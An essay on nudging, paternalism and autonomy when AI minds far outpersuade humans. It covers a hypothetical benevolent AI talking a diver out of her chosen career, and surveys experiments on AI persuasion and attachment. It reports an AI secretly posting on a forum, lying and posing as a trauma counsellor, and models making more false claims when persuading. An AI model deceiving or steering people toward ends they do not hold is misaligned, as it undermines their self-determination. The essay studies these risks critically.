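# Nudging and choice architecture by minds far better at persuasion than humans

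## Nudges, paternalism and minds that persuade better than people

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people pick without taking any option away or making it noticeably more expensive. A cafeteria that puts the fruit ahead of the desserts nudges its customers toward fruit. An employer nudges new staff toward saving by enrolling them in a pension plan that they can leave by sending back a form. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term famous in their book *Nudge* (2008). Nudges work through choice architecture, their term for the order, wording, timing and default settings that people meet when they choose. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings, simpler government forms and GPS devices as nudges.

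In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) also defend nudging as a policy. They argue that employers and governments may steer people toward what is better for them as long as people stay free to choose otherwise. The view is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalistic because it approves of steering them for their own sake, even when their behaviour harms nobody else.

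The people doing the nudging in that argument are cafeteria directors, personnel departments and legislators, who know little about any one person and whose nudges many people ignore. A superior persuader, meaning a mind much better than any human at changing what people believe and do, could leave every option open and still get its way nearly every time. Would the freedom to opt out still protect people's control of their own lives if they had to refuse such a persuader?

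### Soft means, soft targets and other people's ends

Philosophers usually mean more by paternalism than influencing people's choices for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically toward another by interfering with that person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because the first party believes the second will be better off. Seat-belt laws fit this definition, as does a doctor who lies to a patient to spare him distress, but a warning on a cigarette packet does not, since it interferes with nobody. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, use a looser test, on which a policy is paternalistic if its makers chose it to influence people's choices for those people's benefit. The encyclopedia entry remarks that "benevolence" would be just as good a word for this. The looser test also leaves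 open whether a given nudge interferes with someone's autonomy, which is what we most want to know about a very strong nudge.

"Soft paternalism" is even more likely to mislead. In writing about nudges, it usually means steering someone for their own good by mild means, without force or penalties. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used the phrase for a view about which choices others may override, whether by mild means or by force. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, holds that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs flies into a frenzy and grabs a butcher's knife to cut his own throat, others may wrestle it away from him, because the frenzied desire is not his real choice. If someone agrees to a dangerous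 proposal while drunk and ill-informed, others may delay it until morning, but they must let him go ahead if he agrees again when sober and fully informed. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, would override even the fully voluntary choices of competent adults.

Wrestling away the knife is therefore soft in Feinberg's sense, though it isn't mild. A nudge is mild, but it may still work against a choice that someone made sober, informed and after long thought. Feinberg was writing about coercion, above all by the criminal law, and wasn't trying to forbid such nudges. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that a man's own good never justifies compelling him but is a good reason for "reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". Mill was presumably relaxed about persuasion because the persuaders he knew were other people, and a stubborn adult can usually hold out against other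 people. That assumption about relative ability fails when the persuader is far better than any human.

It also matters whose ends a nudge serves. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which Sunstein (2017) illustrates with a GPS in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. The device is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but to a destination the driver picks. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means. A device that drove to a different town because that town was nicer would be paternalistic about ends. Many nudges easily meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard, such as text messages that remind a heart patient to take pills he wants to take but keeps forgetting. Sunstein adds that many people want help with self-control. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem of self-control, 70 percent agreed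 that they did.

The test is hard to apply when people have no settled preference beforehand. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive, generous plan, she would have liked that one and had no interest in switching either. Mary would judge herself better off in both cases, so the employer cannot use her judgement to choose between the plans. Sunstein admits this, and thinks the employer then has to look at Mary's welfare directly. He thinks the test is still useful for ruling out plans she would end up disliking.

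The problem stays fairly small with weak nudgers, because people hold firm views about many of the things that matter most to them. A superior persuader could make it much larger. If it can lead people both to make a choice and to approve of it, their being glad afterwards is poor evidence that the choice served goals they already had.

### Why some choice architecture is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein's main reply to critics of nudging is that nobody can avoid it. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, at random, or maliciously, to make them as fat as possible. She could also try to give them what they would have chosen on their own, but if the arrangement largely decides what they choose, there may be no such choice for her to copy.

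Sunstein and Thaler support this with cases in which the starting point seems to create the preference. New Jersey gave motorists a cheap insurance policy by default, with no right to sue, and let them buy the right back; about 20 percent ended up with it. Pennsylvania included the right by default and let motorists give it up for a lower premium; 75 percent kept it. There is no obvious reason for drivers in neighbouring states to differ that much about lawsuits. In a study of road safety, researchers asked people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, showing some £25 as a first figure and others £75. For one risk, the *most* that the £25 group would pay was £149, while the *least* that the £75 group would pay was £232. It is not clear that people had a set value for safety before the researchers asked.

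Thaler and Sunstein argue that an employer who sets no default and makes every worker decide is still choosing a design that affects the outcome. More workers enrol in the pension than under an opt-in rule, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. Requiring a choice also overrides the wishes of workers who would rather not make one.

Critics in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that "paternalism is inevitable" is itself a framing, and that people tend to accept framings passively, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed. They are right that the argument needs scrutiny, because the cafeteria example shows only that the food must come in *some* order, not that anyone must choose the order with an eye to what people will eat, still less choose the most effective one. Sunstein and Thaler themselves go beyond what is inevitable when they consider moving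 the desserts to a separate place so that diners have to get up for them. They defend this by saying that it helps people with weak self-control and forbids nothing, which may be right but is a separate argument from inevitability.

A digital mind giving advice also cannot avoid influencing people, because it has to put some fact first and some fact last, but it can decide how strongly to influence them. The argument from inevitability doesn't address how strong that influence should be, a question that barely comes up for a cafeteria but matters enormously for a superior persuader.

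### Three things self-determination might require

Self-determination means running one's own life by one's own judgement. It might require open options, so that a person has other courses of action available. It might also require independence, so that they are not carrying out somebody else's will, and it might require a working capacity to judge, so that they can weigh reasons, notice mistakes and change course. The philosopher Joseph Raz asked for something close to all three. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his view as being that autonomy needs appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

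People can lose any one of these and keep the others. A clear-headed prisoner who thinks for herself has too few options. A clever disciple who does whatever his guru suggests has plenty of options and reasons well, but he is living by the guru's plan. Feinberg's man with the knife has lost his judgement, though he is under nobody's influence and has every option he had the day before.

Nudge theory guarantees only that people's options stay open. Sunstein and Thaler say in a footnote that the libertarian half of their view, the right to opt out, adequately accommodates respect for autonomy. But that right protects freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes from autonomy. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Someone can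 therefore tamper with a person's desires without removing any options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and will not use force, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan or make her feel guilty. After any of these, Tonya can still do what she had planned. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a forum essay on what people should want from an AI, makes a similar distinction. It says that coercion narrows a person's options, so an AI with roughly the right goals should be able to recognise and avoid it, but that manipulation is a separate problem.

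Nudging isn't guaranteed to preserve people's capacity to judge either. Automatic enrolment works largely because people put off filling in forms, and the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism points out that this habit of putting things off may get stronger when it keeps turning out well.

Sunstein and Thaler's footnote is reasonable for the cases they had in mind. If a nudge is weak and people can opt out by filling in one form, anyone with a real objection can act on it. Keeping options open then indirectly protects their independence too. But this protection depends on the nudger being weak, and the right to opt out doesn't keep the nudger weak.

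### Humans among more capable minds

This matters most in the setting described in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). A digital mind is, roughly, an AI system that has, or may have, interests and a point of view of its own. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap to copy, so they could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and that others could be far more capable. Some digital minds would live among humans as administrators, advisers and personal assistants.

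Much of their paper is about dividing resources. They argue that a world that gave 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans could be almost ideal for both, because the total would be so large that humans might get over 90 percent of what they could have hoped for from having everything. The hard part is finding an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other". They suggest safeguards, mostly for property, political power and how fast digital minds reproduce. Persuasion would be a less visible way to trample humans, who could keep all their wealth, votes and legal options and still spend their lives doing what their advisers thought best.

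Advisers who mean well and could forbid foolish options still have reasons to nudge instead. One is that they might be wrong. Sunstein and Thaler value the right to opt out as a safeguard against confused or badly motivated planners, and a digital mind that took its own fallibility seriously would want the same protection against itself. It could also learn from refusals. If half the people it steers toward a plan decline, the plan probably doesn't suit them. Another reason is that running their own lives may be part of what is good for people. Mill thought that a man's own way of laying out his existence is best because it is his own, whether or not it is best in itself. On this view, forcing a better life on him would remove some of its value.

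These are good reasons, but the first two share a weakness. A right to refuse catches a planner's mistakes only if the people who should refuse do so. When the planner persuades well enough, almost nobody refuses any plan, good or bad, so the safeguard stops working and the planner stops learning from it. A benevolent mind could sincerely take the lack of refusals as proof that it had judged well.

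Ana, a hypothetical commercial diver, loves her dangerous work. A benevolent digital mind that knows her well thinks she should leave it. The mind will not have her dismissed, cut her pay or keep her off the boat, so she remains free to stay or go.

If Ana has misjudged the risk of diving, and most wants to see her children grow up, the mind can correct her about the means without changing her ends. But if she knows the accident figures and accepts them, the mind wants her to care more about safety and less about diving, which means steering her toward an end she does not hold. Asking whether she would be glad afterwards may not help, because Ana, like Mary, could be content five years from now whether she leaves for an office or keeps diving.

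On Feinberg's view, Ana's choice is voluntary and the life at risk is her own, so nobody may force her out of the job for her own good. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks it fanatical to make that protection absolute. He argues that one should interfere when doing so barely reduces a person's control over her life and the good at stake is enormous. The digital mind could use this argument to justify talking to Ana over dinner, which is much gentler than force and might give her forty more years of life.

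If nearly every diver in Ana's position resigns after a conversation like the one at dinner, and hardly any would have resigned without it, then the conversation keeps divers off the boat about as reliably as locking them out would. It still looks like a slighter interference than a lock, but the only freedom it leaves Ana is that she could have said no.

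## Why ordinary nudges leave people room to refuse

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must leave options open and also be "easy and cheap to avoid", though they admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". The lack of a definition hardly matters for the cafeteria, because anyone can see that reaching past the fruit is easy. It matters a good deal for Ana, who could turn the digital mind down in one sentence but won't if she is like the other divers.

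### What makes a nudge easy to resist

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tries to supply the missing definition of what it means to leave people free to choose. On this account, an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people keep at least the options they had before and can easily decline to go along with it if they don't want to. Declining is easy when a person can become aware of the pressure, can stop the impulse it triggers, and isn't in circumstances that make either hard, such as time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction or deference to authority.

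People can often notice pressure that nobody has announced. Saghai draws on psychological research into unconscious monitoring that alerts people when what they are about to do doesn't fit what they want. A dieter might reach for a pastry because it is at eye level, feel that something is off, and put it back. This monitoring works best for people with firm goals, and people rarely reconsider a choice that feels right.

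Some influences leave every option open but are still not easy to resist. In one of Saghai's examples, a monotonous voice in a television advertisement reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advertisement, but not easily, because the pictures distract them from what they need to hear. Saghai calls this a "behavioural prod" rather than a nudge. A prod and a nudge may use the same technique, but the prod gives the influencer more control.

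Saghai judges how easy an influence is to refuse by what the average person in the target group can manage. The test applies only to people who already have a preference, since someone who doesn't care either way cannot wish to refuse. It therefore doesn't cover Mary, who would be content with whichever health plan her employer gave her. Saghai doesn't count shaping a new preference as a nudge, but doesn't think it is always wrong.

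De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, dispute that people must be aware of a nudge to resist it. They imagine a chief executive who has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and buys that. Liliana, who is on a diet, feels a little tempted, reminds herself why she is dieting, and moves on. Neither knows that anyone arranged the shelves to influence them, yet both seem to resist the nudge fairly easily.

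This seems right, and it means that what Jacob and Liliana already wanted is most of what protects them. Telling people about a nudge may add little protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well on people who knew why it had been picked, which was that defaults are usually effective. De Marco and Douglas suggest that disclosure could even make a pension default harder to leave, because employees might take it as a recommendation from someone who knows better.

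### Control over one's own evaluations

A nudge that people can easily resist might still reduce their autonomy. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make this objection in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They understand autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a pension plan that staff may join gives them a new option. If she instead designs the plan around known weaknesses in their decision-making, she pushes them toward one choice, and their decision then reflects her tactics as well as their own view of the alternatives.

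Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television, too briefly for viewers to notice, and they suppose that this works very well. They think it might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The threat of a fine makes a driver's options worse, but he still considers them and chooses to buckle up, whereas the viewer brushes his teeth without having weighed anything.

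They accept choice architecture when nobody can avoid shaping the choice, and they approve of cooling-off periods, which give people time to think without pushing them either way. They also ask whether a nudge distorts a decision more than the accidental influences it replaces, and cafeteria layouts do fairly well on this comparison. Even then, they say, deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

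That last complaint applies to even the weakest nudge, but it seems minor when a cafeteria manager tries to change what people eat and mostly fails. The complaint about control is more serious, and it depends on how well the influence works. Hausman and Welch had to stipulate that the subliminal messages in their example were highly effective. The nudges that employers and governments actually use vary enormously in how well they work.

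### How strong human nudges are

The standard example of a strong nudge is automatic enrolment in a pension. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the usual summary, that it raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 percent. Both figures come from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), which studied a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new staff automatically in April 1998.

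The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 49 percent group had been at the company a year longer, and people tend to join as time passes. At the same length of service, only 37 percent of that group had joined. But they had been able to join for only three months by then, because the company used to make new staff wait a year. So the true effect on new hires was probably between 37 and 49 percentage points. Choi, Laibson and colleagues note that participation across the whole company rose by only 11 points in the first fifteen months, but the company hadn't automatically enrolled its existing staff.

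We can define a nudger's steering power as the gap between the highest and lowest probability it can give a particular choice while leaving all options open. This employer's steering power over whether new hires joined the plan was at least 37 percentage points.

The default also strongly affected how much people saved. The company enrolled people at 3 percent of their pay, and 76 percent of the participants hired under the new rule were still at that rate when Madrian and Shea looked. Only about 10 percent of the participants hired earlier had picked it. Some of the difference comes from people who would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new hires were at 3 percent but would have chosen a different rate on their own, and most earlier participants had chosen 6 percent or more. So a default meant to help people save probably led some to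 save less, though they could have changed the rate at any time.

Most nudges come nowhere near this. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's behaviour varies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) quotes a comparison in which an effect of that size on IQ would be about six and a half points. But researchers are more likely to publish nudges that worked, and when Mertens and colleagues corrected for a moderate bias of this kind, the average fell to 0.31.

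Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought publication bias was severe. After they corrected for it, the average effect fell to 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. They found strong evidence that nudges that give information have no effect on average. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found a corrected average of about zero.

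Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is zero, since Maier and colleagues found that effects differ from study to study in nearly every category. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the average itself, because both corrections assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 percent of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero would mean that researchers got a great many backfiring results and never published them. That is possible, but the data fit equally well if most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Without assuming a bell curve, Replication Index estimates that the positive effects average 0.37, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.60. That figure leaves out nudges that backfired, so it overstates what someone designing a new nudge should expect.

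The best evidence on typical nudges avoids this dispute. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two large American nudge units, teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 randomised trials, including those that failed, and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those of the nudge units raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and the small size of the academic studies. Dung reports that these averaged 484 participants, against about 10,000 for the nudge units. An effect of 1.4 points means that, on balance, a nudge changes the behaviour of one or two people in every hundred, while the rest do what they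 would have done anyway.

### Why defaults are the exception

A letter about pensions only works if someone opens it, understands it, agrees with it and then acts, and people drop out at every stage. A default works on people who do nothing, and there are usually a lot of them. Before automatic enrolment, employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied had to authorise the deductions, pick a savings rate and choose among the funds. Afterwards, only those who wanted something different from the default had to act.

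Madrian and Shea think that inertia explains much of what they saw, but they also found signs that employees took the default as investment advice from the company. Taking it as advice makes sense for people who have no firm view about savings rates and suspect that the personnel department does. Both explanations depend on people not caring much about the exact outcome, or not yet knowing what they want. Employees would presumably be much more likely to opt out of a default that enrolled them in a religion, since many already have firm views about religion.

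Firm wishes seem to matter for nudges in general. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, and not on whether they are told about the nudge.

### Which protections depend on human limits

Human nudgers leave people this much room partly because they can't make their nudges more effective. Giovanni stocks one shelf for everybody. The pension company gave every new hire the same savings rate, whatever their age or debts, and the records Madrian and Shea used consist of six snapshots over two years. A nudge unit may need thousands of people to detect one small average effect, and it learns very little about any one of them. Nudges made this way suit some people but fail to influence many others.

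Keeping options open doesn't depend on any of this, since even the most capable nudger imaginable could leave every option available. Refusing would also stay easy if ease is measured only by money and paperwork, because Ana can stay on the boat without filling in a form. But Saghai's standard is that people can resist without effort, and thinking takes effort. If the digital mind has a good answer to every reason Ana can come up with, she can keep diving only by working out what is wrong with those answers or by going against what now looks to her like the better argument, whereas a nudge unit's letter doesn't put anyone in that position.

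People's ability to notice pressure is more fragile. Saghai describes an alarm that goes off when a person's behaviour doesn't fit their goals. Crude nudges often set it off because they ignore those goals. A nudger who knew what would feel right to someone could avoid setting it off. Jacob was safe from Giovanni largely because Giovanni didn't know him. Someone who knew about Jacob's training might have sold him the same overpriced snack by calling it recovery food.

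The test of easy resistibility would also need revising. Saghai's appeal to the average person makes sense when everyone gets the same nudge, but it is of little use when a nudger treats each person differently. The phrase "if they didn't want to" is also a problem. By the end of dinner Ana *does* want to resign. She could easily stay if she wanted to, so her resignation passes the test, but it passes because of a wish the digital mind gave her. The natural fix is to ask whether someone who wanted what she wanted before the conversation could still easily refuse. By this standard, a mind that talks nearly every committed diver out of diving has a great deal of control over them, even if its manner is charming.

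Saghai might reply that some of this is rational persuasion, which counts as fully noncontrolling however well it works, because the listener can evaluate the reasons. If the reasons for leaving are good, then perhaps the divers should all leave. This is a fair point when listeners can check what they hear, but it is much less convincing when the speaker is so far ahead of them that they couldn't tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound.

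Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than people used to think, because they do less good than strong ones while some of their moral drawbacks, such as secrecy, are about as large. By the same reasoning, a very effective nudger should be easier to justify. I think this works for secrecy but fails for control, because a nudger's control over people grows with its effectiveness.

 The benefits grow too, so the trade may sometimes be worth making.

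How much protection from influence people need depends on the choice. Saghai holds that everyday health choices often need no special protection, so even influences stronger than a nudge can be acceptable. But Saghai thinks other choices, such as certain decisions about reproduction and the end of life, matter so much to a self-determining life that people should make them as free from others' control as possible. For these, even an easily resistible nudge may be too much. Ana's decision about whether to go on diving is much closer to these than to an everyday health choice.

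## How well AI systems already persuade people

In short text conversations, the best AI systems already change people's minds more than skilled, well-paid human persuaders do, though nobody has built one that could talk nearly every committed diver out of diving. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how these systems persuade people.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, committing to a design and an analysis before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a human or a large language model, the kind of AI behind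 chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much more its participants agreed with the proposal afterwards than the control group did.

The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They started with 132 ordinary survey participants, then ran a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 people and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues that everyone would argue about, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had already had about 10,000 such conversations.

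| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on a scale of opinion. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. These effects are much larger than most people would expect from 15 minutes of texting, though slightly more than half of the opponents still didn't support the proposal. The 13-point shift isn't comparable with the 1.4 percentage points that government nudge units achieve, because that figure counts people who acted rather than changes in opinion.

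Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead, estimated separately for each experiment, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

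Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. Normally it replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human levels, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness.

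These systems won mostly by producing more material, and don't seem to have won by understanding people better than a champion debater does. Limits on output are therefore a possible safeguard. The chat rules may have helped the systems a little, since the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reasonably objects that people may treat fractions of a pound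 very differently from real donations. The experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey, but giving up some of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

### Facts in bulk, accurate or not

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

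The researchers also found that telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that human campaigners favor, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the simpler instruction.

Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

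Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect. Giving the models people's initial views, their reasons for them, and in some cases details such as age and party added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. This counts against the common fear that AI persuades by finding each person's weak spot. But the models had only a few facts about each person and about nine minutes to use them, so the result is weak evidence about how much personalisation would help a mind that has known someone for years.

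When models were told to persuade with facts, more of their claims were wrong. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, about twice the usual share.

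However, the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, so a benevolent mind that stuck to the truth might lose little of its influence.

Listeners can't be relied on to tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied, and false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to feeling that they had learned a lot. Saghai treated rational persuasion as noncontrolling because listeners can evaluate what they hear, but these listeners mostly couldn't, at least not in 14 minutes with new claims arriving faster than they could check them.

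People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which everyone chatted with a language model about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed their partner was human. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Ana might defend diving more vigorously if she thought she could change the digital mind's view. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants what they were talking to, so the AI might have been even more persuasive if participants had known what it was.

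### What lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 to give away, neither the AI nor the canvassers still detectably influenced what they did with it.

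That is more reassuring about opinions, which people can change back, than about decisions. If Ana resigns the morning after the conversation, her old attitude may return only after someone else has taken her job. A persuader who sees her every day could also keep renewing the effect, though these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that supported the 2026 experiments, has also studied longer contact with AI. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of AISI research, which includes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations and that models can infer personal facts about the people they talk to.

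AISI's work on attachment includes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model by directly adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

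At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people liked the AI less and felt less understood by it, yet they became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. The researchers found no benefit to anyone's psychological or social health.

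In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people relied slightly more on the warm versions, where reliance included wanting to discuss problems with them and acting on their advice. The trial doesn't show that attachment makes people easier to persuade, because the researchers weren't trying to change anyone's mind. But it suggests that the right to refuse could become harder to use even if nobody adds a form or a fee. If Ana would be sad to lose the digital mind's company, it is harder for her to tell it that she has heard enough about diving accidents.

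### Why so little of this shows outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in the 2026 American midterm elections for the large advantage campaigns should gain from AI if it persuades better than professionals, and found almost no sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, and Republicans underperformed the polls. This is weak evidence about AI persuasion in conversation, because an advertisement can't respond to the viewer and many other factors affect elections.

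Tadepalli reports that one campaign used AI to text voters and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three voters in every thousand texted. The chatbot may have been very persuasive with those few, but it could not reach the rest.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants had signed up to pay attention and probably didn't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but modest saving. Linch agrees that AI has had much less effect in the world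 than the experiments suggest, and gives this more weight than the experiments.

One reply is that experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments of the kind posted to r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings put the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model post on the forum, it was better at changing minds than about 98 percent of users. It also lied freely, at one point posing as a trauma counsellor. A benevolent and honest mind couldn't use that method, though. The comparison also doesn't answer the point about attention, because people on the forum have already agreed to listen.

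Some AI systems don't need to win anyone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign has to interrupt strangers, but people bring their problems to an adviser or assistant and usually want to hear the answer. The digital mind having dinner with Ana is in the adviser's position. The failure of campaign chatbots is good evidence that AI won't soon sweep elections by text message, but we can't infer much from it about how well an AI adviser could persuade someone who trusts it and consults it every day.

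### What superhuman persuasion would mean

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) sorts persuaders into rough tiers. The lowest is the median human, followed by the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. Above them is the human peak, where Linch puts Bill Clinton talking politics in person and the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than these people in several important respects. Linch ranks current AI systems somewhere between the professional and peak levels in experiments, but only between the median human and the median professional in the world at large. The second estimate covers a much wider set of skills, such as maintaining relationships and building movements, and is closer to what a superhuman persuader would need.

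Superhuman persuasion in this sense doesn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. Clinton had neither, and many people turned him down. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that it needn't involve manipulation either, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI that was extraordinarily good at finding such actions would be a superhuman persuader even if it never tricked anyone.

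The digital mind might find Ana a job training rescue divers near her children's school, starting the week after her contract ends. It might also introduce her to an old colleague who made the same move and doesn't regret it. She could refuse any of this. But a mind that could find an equally good fit for almost every diver would get nearly all of them to leave the boats, using only what a good friend with enough time could have said.

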